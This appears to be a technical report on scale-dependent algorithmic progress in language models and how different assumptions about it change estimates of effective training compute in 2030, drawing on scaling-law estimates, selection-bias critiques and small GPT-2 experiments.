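# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress and effective compute in 2030

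## Effective compute and three assumptions about algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It comes from better model designs, better training procedures and, as researchers usually measure it, better training data. Developers have also used far more computation on each generation of models. Forecasters combine the two trends in effective compute, which is the physical computation of a training run multiplied by the gain from better methods. Effective compute in 2030 will depend partly on how many chips developers can buy and power, and partly on how the gain behaves. The gain may be one multiplier that rises every year and applies to any training run, it may depend on the size of the run, or it may depend on how much computation developers can use to look for improvements.

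### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A developer trains it by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text and adjusting the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation (FLOP), and the model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. For most language models, training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

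Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly from what came before. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Extra compute can shrink the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a formula for how fast it shrinks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

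L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

Here L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, and P, Q, p and q are constants. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best proportions, both fractions fall at the same rate, and the law reduces to a single power of training compute C:

L − E = A·C^(−a), with a = pq/(p + q)

The scaling exponent, a, is about 0.15 using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and other studies find lower values. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times more compute lowers reducible loss by about 21 percent, and halving it takes about a thousand times more. Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. At the same exponent, a new method that cuts reducible loss by 10 percent at every scale has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.9.

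### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

That last figure is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and a new method needs 2 × 10²². The gain is 3, so a developer who uses 2 × 10²² FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer then uses 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that the gain is still 3 in the larger run. If the gain has grown to 5, effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

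The old method in such a comparison is called the reference algorithm, and a figure for effective compute means little unless the reference algorithm is specified. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a series of increasingly large transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with one further efficiency improvement added to each. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, an older architecture, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against a plain transformer.

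The definition also fails if the old method stops improving at some loss. No amount of compute lets it reach a lower loss, so the gain is undefined below that point. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is also hard to fit into the definition. Anson Ho, in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that distillation cuts the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not make higher ones reachable on the same budget. The term is not quite settled either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" for a different quantity, the research work that AI systems can supply from a given stock of chips.

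### Three assumptions about the gain

Many forecasts rest on what one can call the calendar assumption. The gain G is one multiplier, it grows with the date t, and it applies at every scale:

G(t) = e^(g(t − t₀))

Here g is the annual growth rate and t₀ is the starting date. Ho and colleagues assume this in their statistical model, where "effective" parameters and "effective" data both grow exponentially with the year of publication, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. Their central estimate is that it doubles about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the same assumption to *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, and to GATE, an economic model of AI automation. Taken literally, the assumption implies that all developers have equally good methods on any given day, which Anson Ho, looking back on his own paper, calls clearly false.

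Under the scale assumption, the gain is a function of training compute:

G(C) = k·C^γ

Under the scale assumption, once a method has been invented, its gain rises only because developers train larger models. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, algorithmic progress shifts the whole line left under the calendar assumption and makes it steeper under the scale assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same contrast and assumes only the shift for its main estimate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, describes a hypothetical method worth a factor of 2 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at about 10²⁵. A power law through those two points has an exponent γ of about 0.27.

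The experiment assumption concerns discovery. Developers find improvements by running trials, and experiment compute, here X, is the FLOP they spend on trial runs apart from the final training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dG/dt ∝ G^(1−β)·X^λ

The exponent λ governs how much faster progress goes with more experiment compute, and β how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by G makes the growth rate of the gain proportional to X^λ/G^β. If the gain runs ahead of experiment compute, the denominator swells and growth slows; if it lags, growth picks up. It settles where numerator and denominator grow at the same pace, which is where

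growth rate of G = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

At recent rates of compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues reckon, the adjustment has a half-life of months.

They call the assumption contestable, and it is, because the equation leaves out researchers. When they add human labour, halving the growth of compute still slows their capability measure by about 45 percent, compared with 50 before. But that result depends on how the equation combines labour with compute, and Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can readily substitute for experiment compute in the first model, but hardly at all in the second, which allows for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models.

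The scale and experiment assumptions can both be true. A method that helps only in large runs may go unnoticed until somebody can afford large trials. The experiment assumption can also hold without the scale assumption, because an improvement that helps models of every size equally may still take many trials to find.

### How a gain comes to grow with compute

The scale assumption follows from two scaling laws with different exponents. Let the old method have a reducible loss of A·C₁^(−a) when it uses compute C₁, and the new method B·C₂^(−b) when it uses C₂, with b greater than a. Both must share the same irreducible loss, which is reasonable if researchers test them on the same text. The two methods perform equally when

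A·C₁^(−a) = B·C₂^(−b)

and the gain is the ratio C₁/C₂. Solving for C₂ and substituting gives the gain in terms of the old method's compute:

G = (A/B)^(1/b) · C₁^(1 − a/b)

Solving for C₁ gives the same gain in terms of the new method's compute:

G = (A/B)^(1/a) · C₂^(b/a − 1)

If a equals b, both powers are zero, so the gain is constant and the innovation is scale-invariant. If b is larger than a, the gain rises without limit as compute grows, as long as the power laws hold. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks. When the exponents differ, the two methods do equally well on equal budgets at a crossing point, and below it the method with the larger exponent does worse.

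The distinction between C₁ and C₂ can change a forecast substantially. Forethought, for example, gives a factor of 1,000 "at about 10²⁵ FLOP". If 10²⁵ is the old method's compute, the new method uses 10²² FLOP and effective compute is 10²⁵. If 10²⁵ is the physical compute used with the new method, effective compute is 10²⁸. Gundlach and colleagues define their gain as a function of the old method's compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) defines the gain at a fixed loss and gives the old method's compute as an alternative index.

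Effective compute needs the version in C₂. A forecast for 2030 starts from the FLOP that developers will physically spend with the methods of 2030, and it multiplies that number by a gain. The gain must therefore be the one that applies at that number:

effective compute = C₂·G = (A/B)^(1/a) · C₂^(b/a)

Suppose a is 0.08, b is 0.10, and the two methods cross at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method is 10⁸ times above the crossing point. The gain is this ratio raised to the power b/a − 1, which is 0.25, so the gain is 100 and effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula for the old method's compute uses a power of 0.2 instead. Putting 10²⁶ into that formula by mistake would give a gain of about 40, which is 2.5 times too low. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers, the power is about 0.39 for the new method's compute and 0.28 for the old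 method's.

None of this shows that real innovations change the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that improvements to the constant are more common. Scale dependence can also arise without a change in the exponent, since a poor rule for dividing compute between parameters and data can be slightly inefficient at one scale and very inefficient at another.

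### Why the record cannot easily separate them

If training compute grows by a steady factor each year, C is proportional to e^(ht). Under the scale assumption, the gain is then proportional to e^(γht), which is the calendar formula with g = γh. If experiment compute also grows steadily, the gain is exponential under the experiment assumption too. An analyst who sees only the dates and the gains will therefore find the same straight line on a logarithmic plot under all three assumptions.

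Compute has grown roughly exponentially in the past. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models, and Whitfill and colleagues find roughly exponential growth in OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of new algorithms and larger runs are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

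The three assumptions predict different gains once the growth of compute changes. The table uses invented values. Under each assumption, the gain initially doubles each year while both kinds of compute grow fourfold, so γ and λ/β are both 0.5. The last three columns show the yearly growth of the gain once that growth has settled.

| Training compute, per year | Experiment compute, per year | Calendar assumption | Scale assumption | Experiment assumption |
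|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 2× | 2× | 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Fixed | 4× | 2× | None | 2× |
| 4× | Fixed | 2× | 2× | Slows toward none |

A general slowdown in compute (the second row) separates the calendar assumption from the other two, but those two still give the same predictions. Telling them apart requires either that training and experiment compute change at different rates, or trials that compare old and new methods side by side at several sizes. Such trials test the scale assumption directly, without waiting for the two kinds of compute to diverge.

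A legal cap on training runs would resemble the third row. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. On the calendar assumption, five years at that rate would multiply effective compute under the cap by 243. On the scale assumption, methods already in use would add nothing further at 10²⁴ FLOP, so any increase would have to come from new methods.

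### Effective compute in forecasts of automated research

The same problem is more acute for forecasters who study the automation of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. To study whether this loop could accelerate without more chips, forecasters need a common unit for software and hardware. Effective compute provides one, so they can hold physical compute fixed and ask how fast the gain from better algorithms can still grow.

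But past rates of progress are least informative when physical compute is fixed. Anson Ho writes that he knows of no model of such an acceleration that counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress, and that the models could therefore greatly overstate what research effort achieves by itself. Forethought agrees that this is a reason to expect slower progress at constant compute, but also sees a reason to expect faster progress. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, an acceleration that began at 10³² FLOP might include many that were out of reach at 10²⁷.

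## Estimates from the record of published models

Most of the figures that forecasters use for past algorithmic progress come from released models. For each model, a researcher needs a release date, a measure of performance, and either an estimate of training compute or the parameter and token counts that determine it. Researchers commonly estimate a rate of progress from these data either by tracking the least compute that any model has used so far to reach a fixed score, or by fitting an equation that relates performance to compute and date.

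### The 2024 estimate of about 3× a year

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation, and forecasters still usually start from their result. They collected more than 400 language models, of which 231, published between 2012 and 2023, came with enough information to use. Each model had a score on one of three old collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The fitted equation adds the date to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

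L = P·N^(−p)·e^(−u(t − t₀)) + Q·D^(−q)·e^(−v(t − t₀))

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the publication date. The constants u and v measure how fast each term shrinks as t increases, with N and D held fixed. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and they found that including it made little difference to the rate.

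The number of parameters needed for a given loss falls at an annual rate of u/p, and the number of tokens at v/q. Training compute is proportional to ND, so it falls at the sum of the two rates. The estimates are p = 0.068, q = 0.040, u = 0.004 and v = 0.036, which give rates of about 0.06 and 0.90, or 0.96 together. At that rate the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and found a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which most people round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6×, which matches this interval.

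Almost all of the estimated gain is on the data side, but the split is unreliable. Neither u nor v is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one comes out high in a resample, the other comes out low, and only their total is reasonably stable. The total also depends heavily on p and q, because they are the denominators. If the fitted values of these exponents are too small, extra parameters and tokens look less useful than they are, and any improvement over time looks equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

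Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the study's best-known estimate, a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000×, though they would not expect one, since early researchers are unlikely to have trained models on very large budgets. Compounding magnifies the uncertainty in the halving time. Over a decade, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000×, while the ends of its uncertainty interval give about 340× and 100 million×.

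Ho and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence. Some innovations, such as a particular way of splitting text into tokens, may lose their value as models grow, and recent innovations may do little or nothing for small models. They therefore see no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule developers used for dividing compute between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain from this correction grows with model size, from 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, to 4× for one the size of PaLM, a far larger Google model from 2022.

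Their estimate for the transformer hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵. But this is close to an assumption, because in their equation switching to a transformer multiplies the loss by the same constant in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

The other method needs fewer assumptions, and Ho and colleagues used it as a check. They looked for later models that roughly matched the performance of three older ones and measured how fast the required compute fell. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. The estimated halving time varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

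Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses image classifiers to explain why the choice of threshold matters so much. Early methods can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. To reach a hard one, they might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, which makes algorithms seem responsible for almost all of the progress.

Aaron Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers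 can train on the first model's outputs and already know that the goal is attainable. Effective compute in 2030 depends on the frontier rate, so Scher's estimates are only indirect evidence about it.

Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and divided the index into levels five points apart. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that weights the levels by his own judgement of their reliability gives a 57-fold fall, rounded to "60×" in the paper's title.

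The individual slopes run from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much. As Scher says, nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result, but when Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

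The commenter conceded that point and raised others that are harder to answer. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for benchmarks, and the benchmark questions are more likely to have leaked into the training data. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, so they use less compute in training but more each time they run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a rate of roughly 40× a year, but the newer model also uses many more tokens per answer. Based on all this and earlier studies, Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

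### Combining many benchmarks

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends because models reach the maximum score within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by placing 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks that overlap in the models they cover. It then relates capability to training compute C:

capability = k·ln C + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. Anson Ho and his co-authors estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share algorithms and data. The average across the families is 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6,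 each year.

The range is 1× to 50×, mostly because k is uncertain. The central estimate is 4× with the value of k from Llama 2 (0.20) and 20× with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Anson Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also tried the fixed-score method and got a median of 10×, but they put this result in an appendix because they had little data. Scher objects that their preferred method has even less data, since it estimates k from only twelve models.

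Estimating k from every model with known compute raises it to 0.22 and lowers the rate to 2.7×. This k is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date instead raises the rate to 20×. These two central estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, although both use the same capability scores.

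| Source and method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fitted equation | 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Same paper, k from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Same paper, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Same paper, fixed score | 10× | 2–400× (range of results) |
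| Scher, catch-up, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time-horizon model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The last row is the best guess in Anson Ho's 2026 post for Epoch AI, which also collects most of the other estimates. This estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. The older figures mostly leave it out because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The post also reports a much wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64×, from a recalculation with updated data.

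Anson Ho calls the evidence shoddy but still thinks that "several times per year" is right, partly because different methods all allow such rates. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. This implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year. But a rate of 10× a year would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and suspects that better data and scale-dependent innovations account for the difference.

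Agreement between estimates is weaker support than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the 2024 rate with the fall in the price of running models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test falls by 3.22× a year (90 percent interval 1.54× to 6.75×), which the paper treats as agreeing with the 2024 rate. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post, attributes most of the fall in price to distillation from ever better large models. If that is right, the fall in price matches a measure of training efficiency largely by coincidence.

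### Selection bias

The 2024 equation ignores differences between developers' methods, yet each developer decides how much data and compute to use partly in view of how good its methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the estimate. To keep the algebra simple, he supposes that parameters are unlimited and that there is no irreducible loss. The equation then becomes

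ln L = ln Q − q·ln D − v(t − t₀) − q·ε

where ε is how far a developer's data efficiency is above or below the average for that date. Nobody outside the company can observe ε, so an analyst has to fit the equation without the last term.

Suppose developers with more data also have better algorithms, perhaps because teams that handle data well also do the rest of the work well. Both advantages lower their models' loss, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data, so the estimate of q is too high. Since datasets have also grown over time, the regression attributes too little of the improvement to the date, and the estimate of v is too low. The rate of progress is v/q, so both errors make algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

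The estimated rate of progress is too high if developers with better algorithms tend to use less data. A company whose algorithms give it the best model has little reason to pay for a larger dataset, while a rival with worse algorithms may use more data to make up for them. The estimate of q is then too low. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ in the simulation.

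Whitfill uses controlled experiments to judge which case holds. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data with the same algorithms, which rules out selection, and the exponent q from those experiments is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.040 is much lower, which suggests the negative correlation. If v stays the same, replacing 0.040 with 0.37 in the denominator makes the rate about nine times smaller.

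That factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiplier. An 8.4-month halving time corresponds to a gain of 2.7× a year. Dividing the growth rate by nine reduces the gain to about 1.1× a year and lengthens the halving time to more than six years. In his post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The full factor of nine is hard to believe, though, and Whitfill's own equation gives a reason. He assumes that ε has no trend over time. The average yearly fall in ln L is then the same however the regression divides it between data and date. If s is the yearly growth of ln D, and the 2024 estimates serve as rough inputs,

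q·s + v = 0.040·s + 0.036

Setting q to 0.37 gives v = 0.036 − 0.33·s, which is negative when datasets grow by more than about 12 percent a year. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the experimental exponent, taken literally, would imply that algorithms have been getting worse. More likely, much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.040 is unrelated to selection.

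The two studies may also differ for other reasons. The experimental exponent applies to the reducible loss, while the preferred equation of Ho and colleagues has no irreducible term, though they got similar exponents when they added one. They also point to the range of their data. About 80 percent of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument and says that the two studies could differ for many reasons.

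The bias would also be smaller if developers' methods differed less on any given date, or if the quality of their methods had little influence on how much data they used. It would change sign if the leading developers also had the largest datasets, which seems at least as plausible for recent years as a leader that saves on data. Estimating the effect of compute within one family of models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, removes the problem from k but not from the trend in b, which still depends on which companies chose to train the frontier models. Whitfill proposes either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding variation in compute that is unrelated to a developer's algorithms.

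### Shift or slope

These estimates give little evidence about whether the gain is the same at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how the 2024 method could count a gain from greater scale as progress over time. Suppose that the transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, and that nobody improves anything else in between. An analyst who assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale and grows with time would find an extra tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39 percent a year, even though only the scale had changed.

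If an equation uses one set of exponents for both architectures, the fitted values will fall between those that fit each architecture separately and will be too low for transformers. As developers scale transformers up, the loss then falls faster than the equation predicts from compute alone. Later models are also larger, so the difference shows up in the date terms.

Ho and colleagues tried equations with more flexible exponents, including exponents that change over time. These equations typically explain between 88 and 91 percent of the variation in models held out from the fit, compared with about 91 percent for their preferred equation. The difference is too small to show which equation is right.

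Tracking a fixed score can at least exclude an extreme version of the scale assumption. If developers had only scaled up the methods of 2018, the least compute needed for a given score would soon have stopped falling. Scher finds that it fell between 2023 and 2025 at every level for which he could draw a line. Some of this fall may reflect first models, like Grok 3, that used more compute than necessary, but new methods, better data or distillation must account for much of the rest. The new methods could themselves be scale-dependent, in which case the requirement should fall faster at high capability levels than at low ones. Scher's slopes show no such pattern. The requirement fell by about 16× a year at the lowest level, 9× at a score of 20, 210× at 25, 17× at 30 and 6× at 60. Each line is drawn through at most eight models.

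One can also hold compute fixed and measure how much capability rises each year. Under the calendar assumption, the rise should be the same at every budget, while scale-dependent innovations should produce a larger rise at larger budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a rise of 1.6 units a year near 10²³ FLOP, 0.3 near 10²⁴, 0.8 near 10²⁵, 0.2 near 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 near 4 × 10²⁶. Each figure is based on three to ten models, so the differences between them are mostly noise.

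A proper test of scale dependence would need good models trained with very different amounts of compute for each generation of methods, and developers rarely produce them. Nobody has trained a 2018 design with 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies seldom publish small models built with exactly the same methods as their largest ones. The paper says "we do not have sufficient data to test this scale-dependence of algorithmic progress", so it assumes a constant gain.

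A larger dataset may help detect scale dependence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the upper boundary of the scores that developers achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute and tracks how that boundary moves over time. A boundary that rises more at large compute budgets than at small ones would be a sign of scale dependence. But benchmark scores level off near the maximum, which could hide gains that grow with compute. The record also doesn't show what any developer's methods would have achieved on a different budget.

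## Tests of model and data improvements at small scale

In a controlled experiment, one team trains all the models and decides what to change, which avoids the selection bias found in the historical record. But training runs are expensive, so independent researchers mostly run such experiments on models far smaller than the ones forecasters care about. A 2025 study adds design changes to a small transformer while keeping the data the same. A 2026 study also varies the data and finds that this produces the larger gain.

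### Sorting innovations by the compute they need

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work by Josephson, Jack Sanderson and three others at the University of Chicago's XLab. They read the literature on successive GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models, assuming that models within a family share roughly the same training data, and identified recurring design changes. They call a change compute-independent if it helps both small and large models, and compute-dependent if it helps only when there is a lot of compute and does little for small models or even harms them.

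These labels don't quite match scale-invariant and scale-dependent. A change that gives a 2× gain in a small model and a 20× gain in a large one is scale-dependent, but it is compute-independent by Josephson's definition because it already helps in the small model.

Sanderson and colleagues sorted the changes largely by which models used them. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable, has appeared in models of every size since 2016. Other changes appear mainly in the largest models. Developers adopt a design for many reasons, including the cost of serving users, so adoption is weak evidence of how much training compute the design saves.

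The team also estimated each gain from published results, sometimes with simple arithmetic. For rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, they compared a model of 65 million parameters with an older one of 110 million. The two performed about equally after the same number of training steps, so the estimated gain is 110/65, or 1.7×.

The estimate for mixture-of-experts models relies partly on DeepSeek-V3. Each token in such a model passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while the Llama model took 30.8 million, also 11 times as many, on more powerful chips.

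Josephson reasonably takes DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better methods can partly make up for scarce hardware. He adds that its most valuable innovations were compute-dependent, but comparing one pair of models at a single scale cannot show how a gain changes with scale. DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the Llama model in its attention design, numerical precision and data.

Sanderson and colleagues cite two smaller DeepSeek models. One with 2 billion parameters matched another mixture-of-experts model that used 1.5 times its expert computation. One with 16 billion matched Llama 2 7B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5×. The two results don't form a trend because the baseline changed along with the scale.

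### The test on a small GPT-2

The team then trained a reduced version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 50,000 steps. They added the changes one at a time and looked for the step at which each altered model reached the loss the baseline had at step 25,000 or step 50,000.

Josephson puts the model at about 165 million parameters, but the published settings, with 8 layers and a width of 512, imply about 50 million. Running time and chip utilisation imply about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, which fits the smaller count. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about two million times as much compute.

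| Innovation | Class | Gain estimated from literature | Gain in the test, as published | Gain in the test, from steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 10–50× | Not tested | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.84× | About 0.5×, then dropped | – |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× in training | 0.91× | 0.92× |
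| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 2.2–2.4× | 2.2–2.3× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7× | 1.4–1.5× | 1.3–1.4× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 2–4× | 0.7–0.8× | 0.9–1.1× |
| Last three together | Independent | – | 3.0–3.1× | 3.5–3.6× |

The last column corrects for how the team estimated FLOP, which was to multiply the number of steps by the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data within the chip, so it raised that share from 11.3 to 15.0 percent. Under this formula, the higher share looks like extra computation, so FlashAttention appears to be a loss. But FLOP depends on speed multiplied by running time, and the running time fell from 330 minutes to 250. All the runs used almost the same number of FLOP, so the ratio of steps is enough to compare them.

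With the correction, FlashAttention saves no FLOP, as expected, though it saves a quarter of the time. The correction probably also explains why the combined gain is 3.0–3.1× in the published table but 3.5× in both the abstract and Josephson's account.

Faster code still saves money, but a forecaster can count the saving twice. If an estimate of physical compute accounts for chip utilization, it already includes the speedup from FlashAttention, so adding that speedup to the algorithmic gain counts it again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some developers' claims of very fast progress may contain this kind of double counting.

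### Why multi-query attention shows nothing in a small model

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it use information from earlier tokens when processing each token. It consists of several parallel units called heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between a token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much the earlier token's value contributes to the result. A model generates text one token at a time and keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them.

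In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, so the store shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads. The Chicago team's model has 8 heads and a maximum input of 512 tokens, and its full store takes about 8 megabytes at two bytes per number. Cutting that to 1 megabyte makes no practical difference on a chip with tens of gigabytes of memory. The saving matters a great deal for a model with 100 layers and a width of 12,000, whose full store would take about 48 gigabytes for each text of 10,000 tokens.

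Size is only part of the explanation. Multi-query attention saves time mostly when a model generates text, not when it trains, because training processes all the tokens of a text at once. In the translation model that Sanderson and colleagues cite, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a speedup of about 12×. Training time per token barely changed, from 13.2 microseconds to 13.0, and the model's predictions became very slightly worse.

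The test measured the wrong thing, because multi-query attention would probably not improve loss per training FLOP in a large model either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as an innovation that made long texts practical to process but reduced quality somewhat, though later designs recovered most of that quality. Making long texts practical may be very valuable, but it doesn't steepen the curve of loss against training compute.

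### What one small test can show

Multi-query attention was also the only compute-dependent innovation that the team tested properly. Mixture of experts was impractical in such a small model. They dropped sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, because their implementation did unnecessary work. They say its poor result, a gain of about 0.5×, would still be consistent with compute dependence.

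If a new method does worse than the old one in a small model, the result is equally consistent with the new method having a better scaling exponent and with it being useless at every size. Only trials at several sizes can distinguish these two cases. Josephson lists the lack of such trials among the limitations and says that the classification rests on the literature combined with the small test.

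The test gives good evidence that at least some innovations can be detected without a large training run, since layer normalisation and rotary embeddings save compute in a model that a university group can afford to train. It doesn't establish that their gains stay the same at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The claim that the largest gains are compute-dependent therefore rests on the literature, above all on the Chicago estimate of 10–50× for the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7×, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3× to 45.7×, so most of the Chicago range is possible but the middle of it looks high. They add that a 7× gain is roughly 20 percent of all algorithmic progress over nine years, calculated with logarithms because gains multiply.

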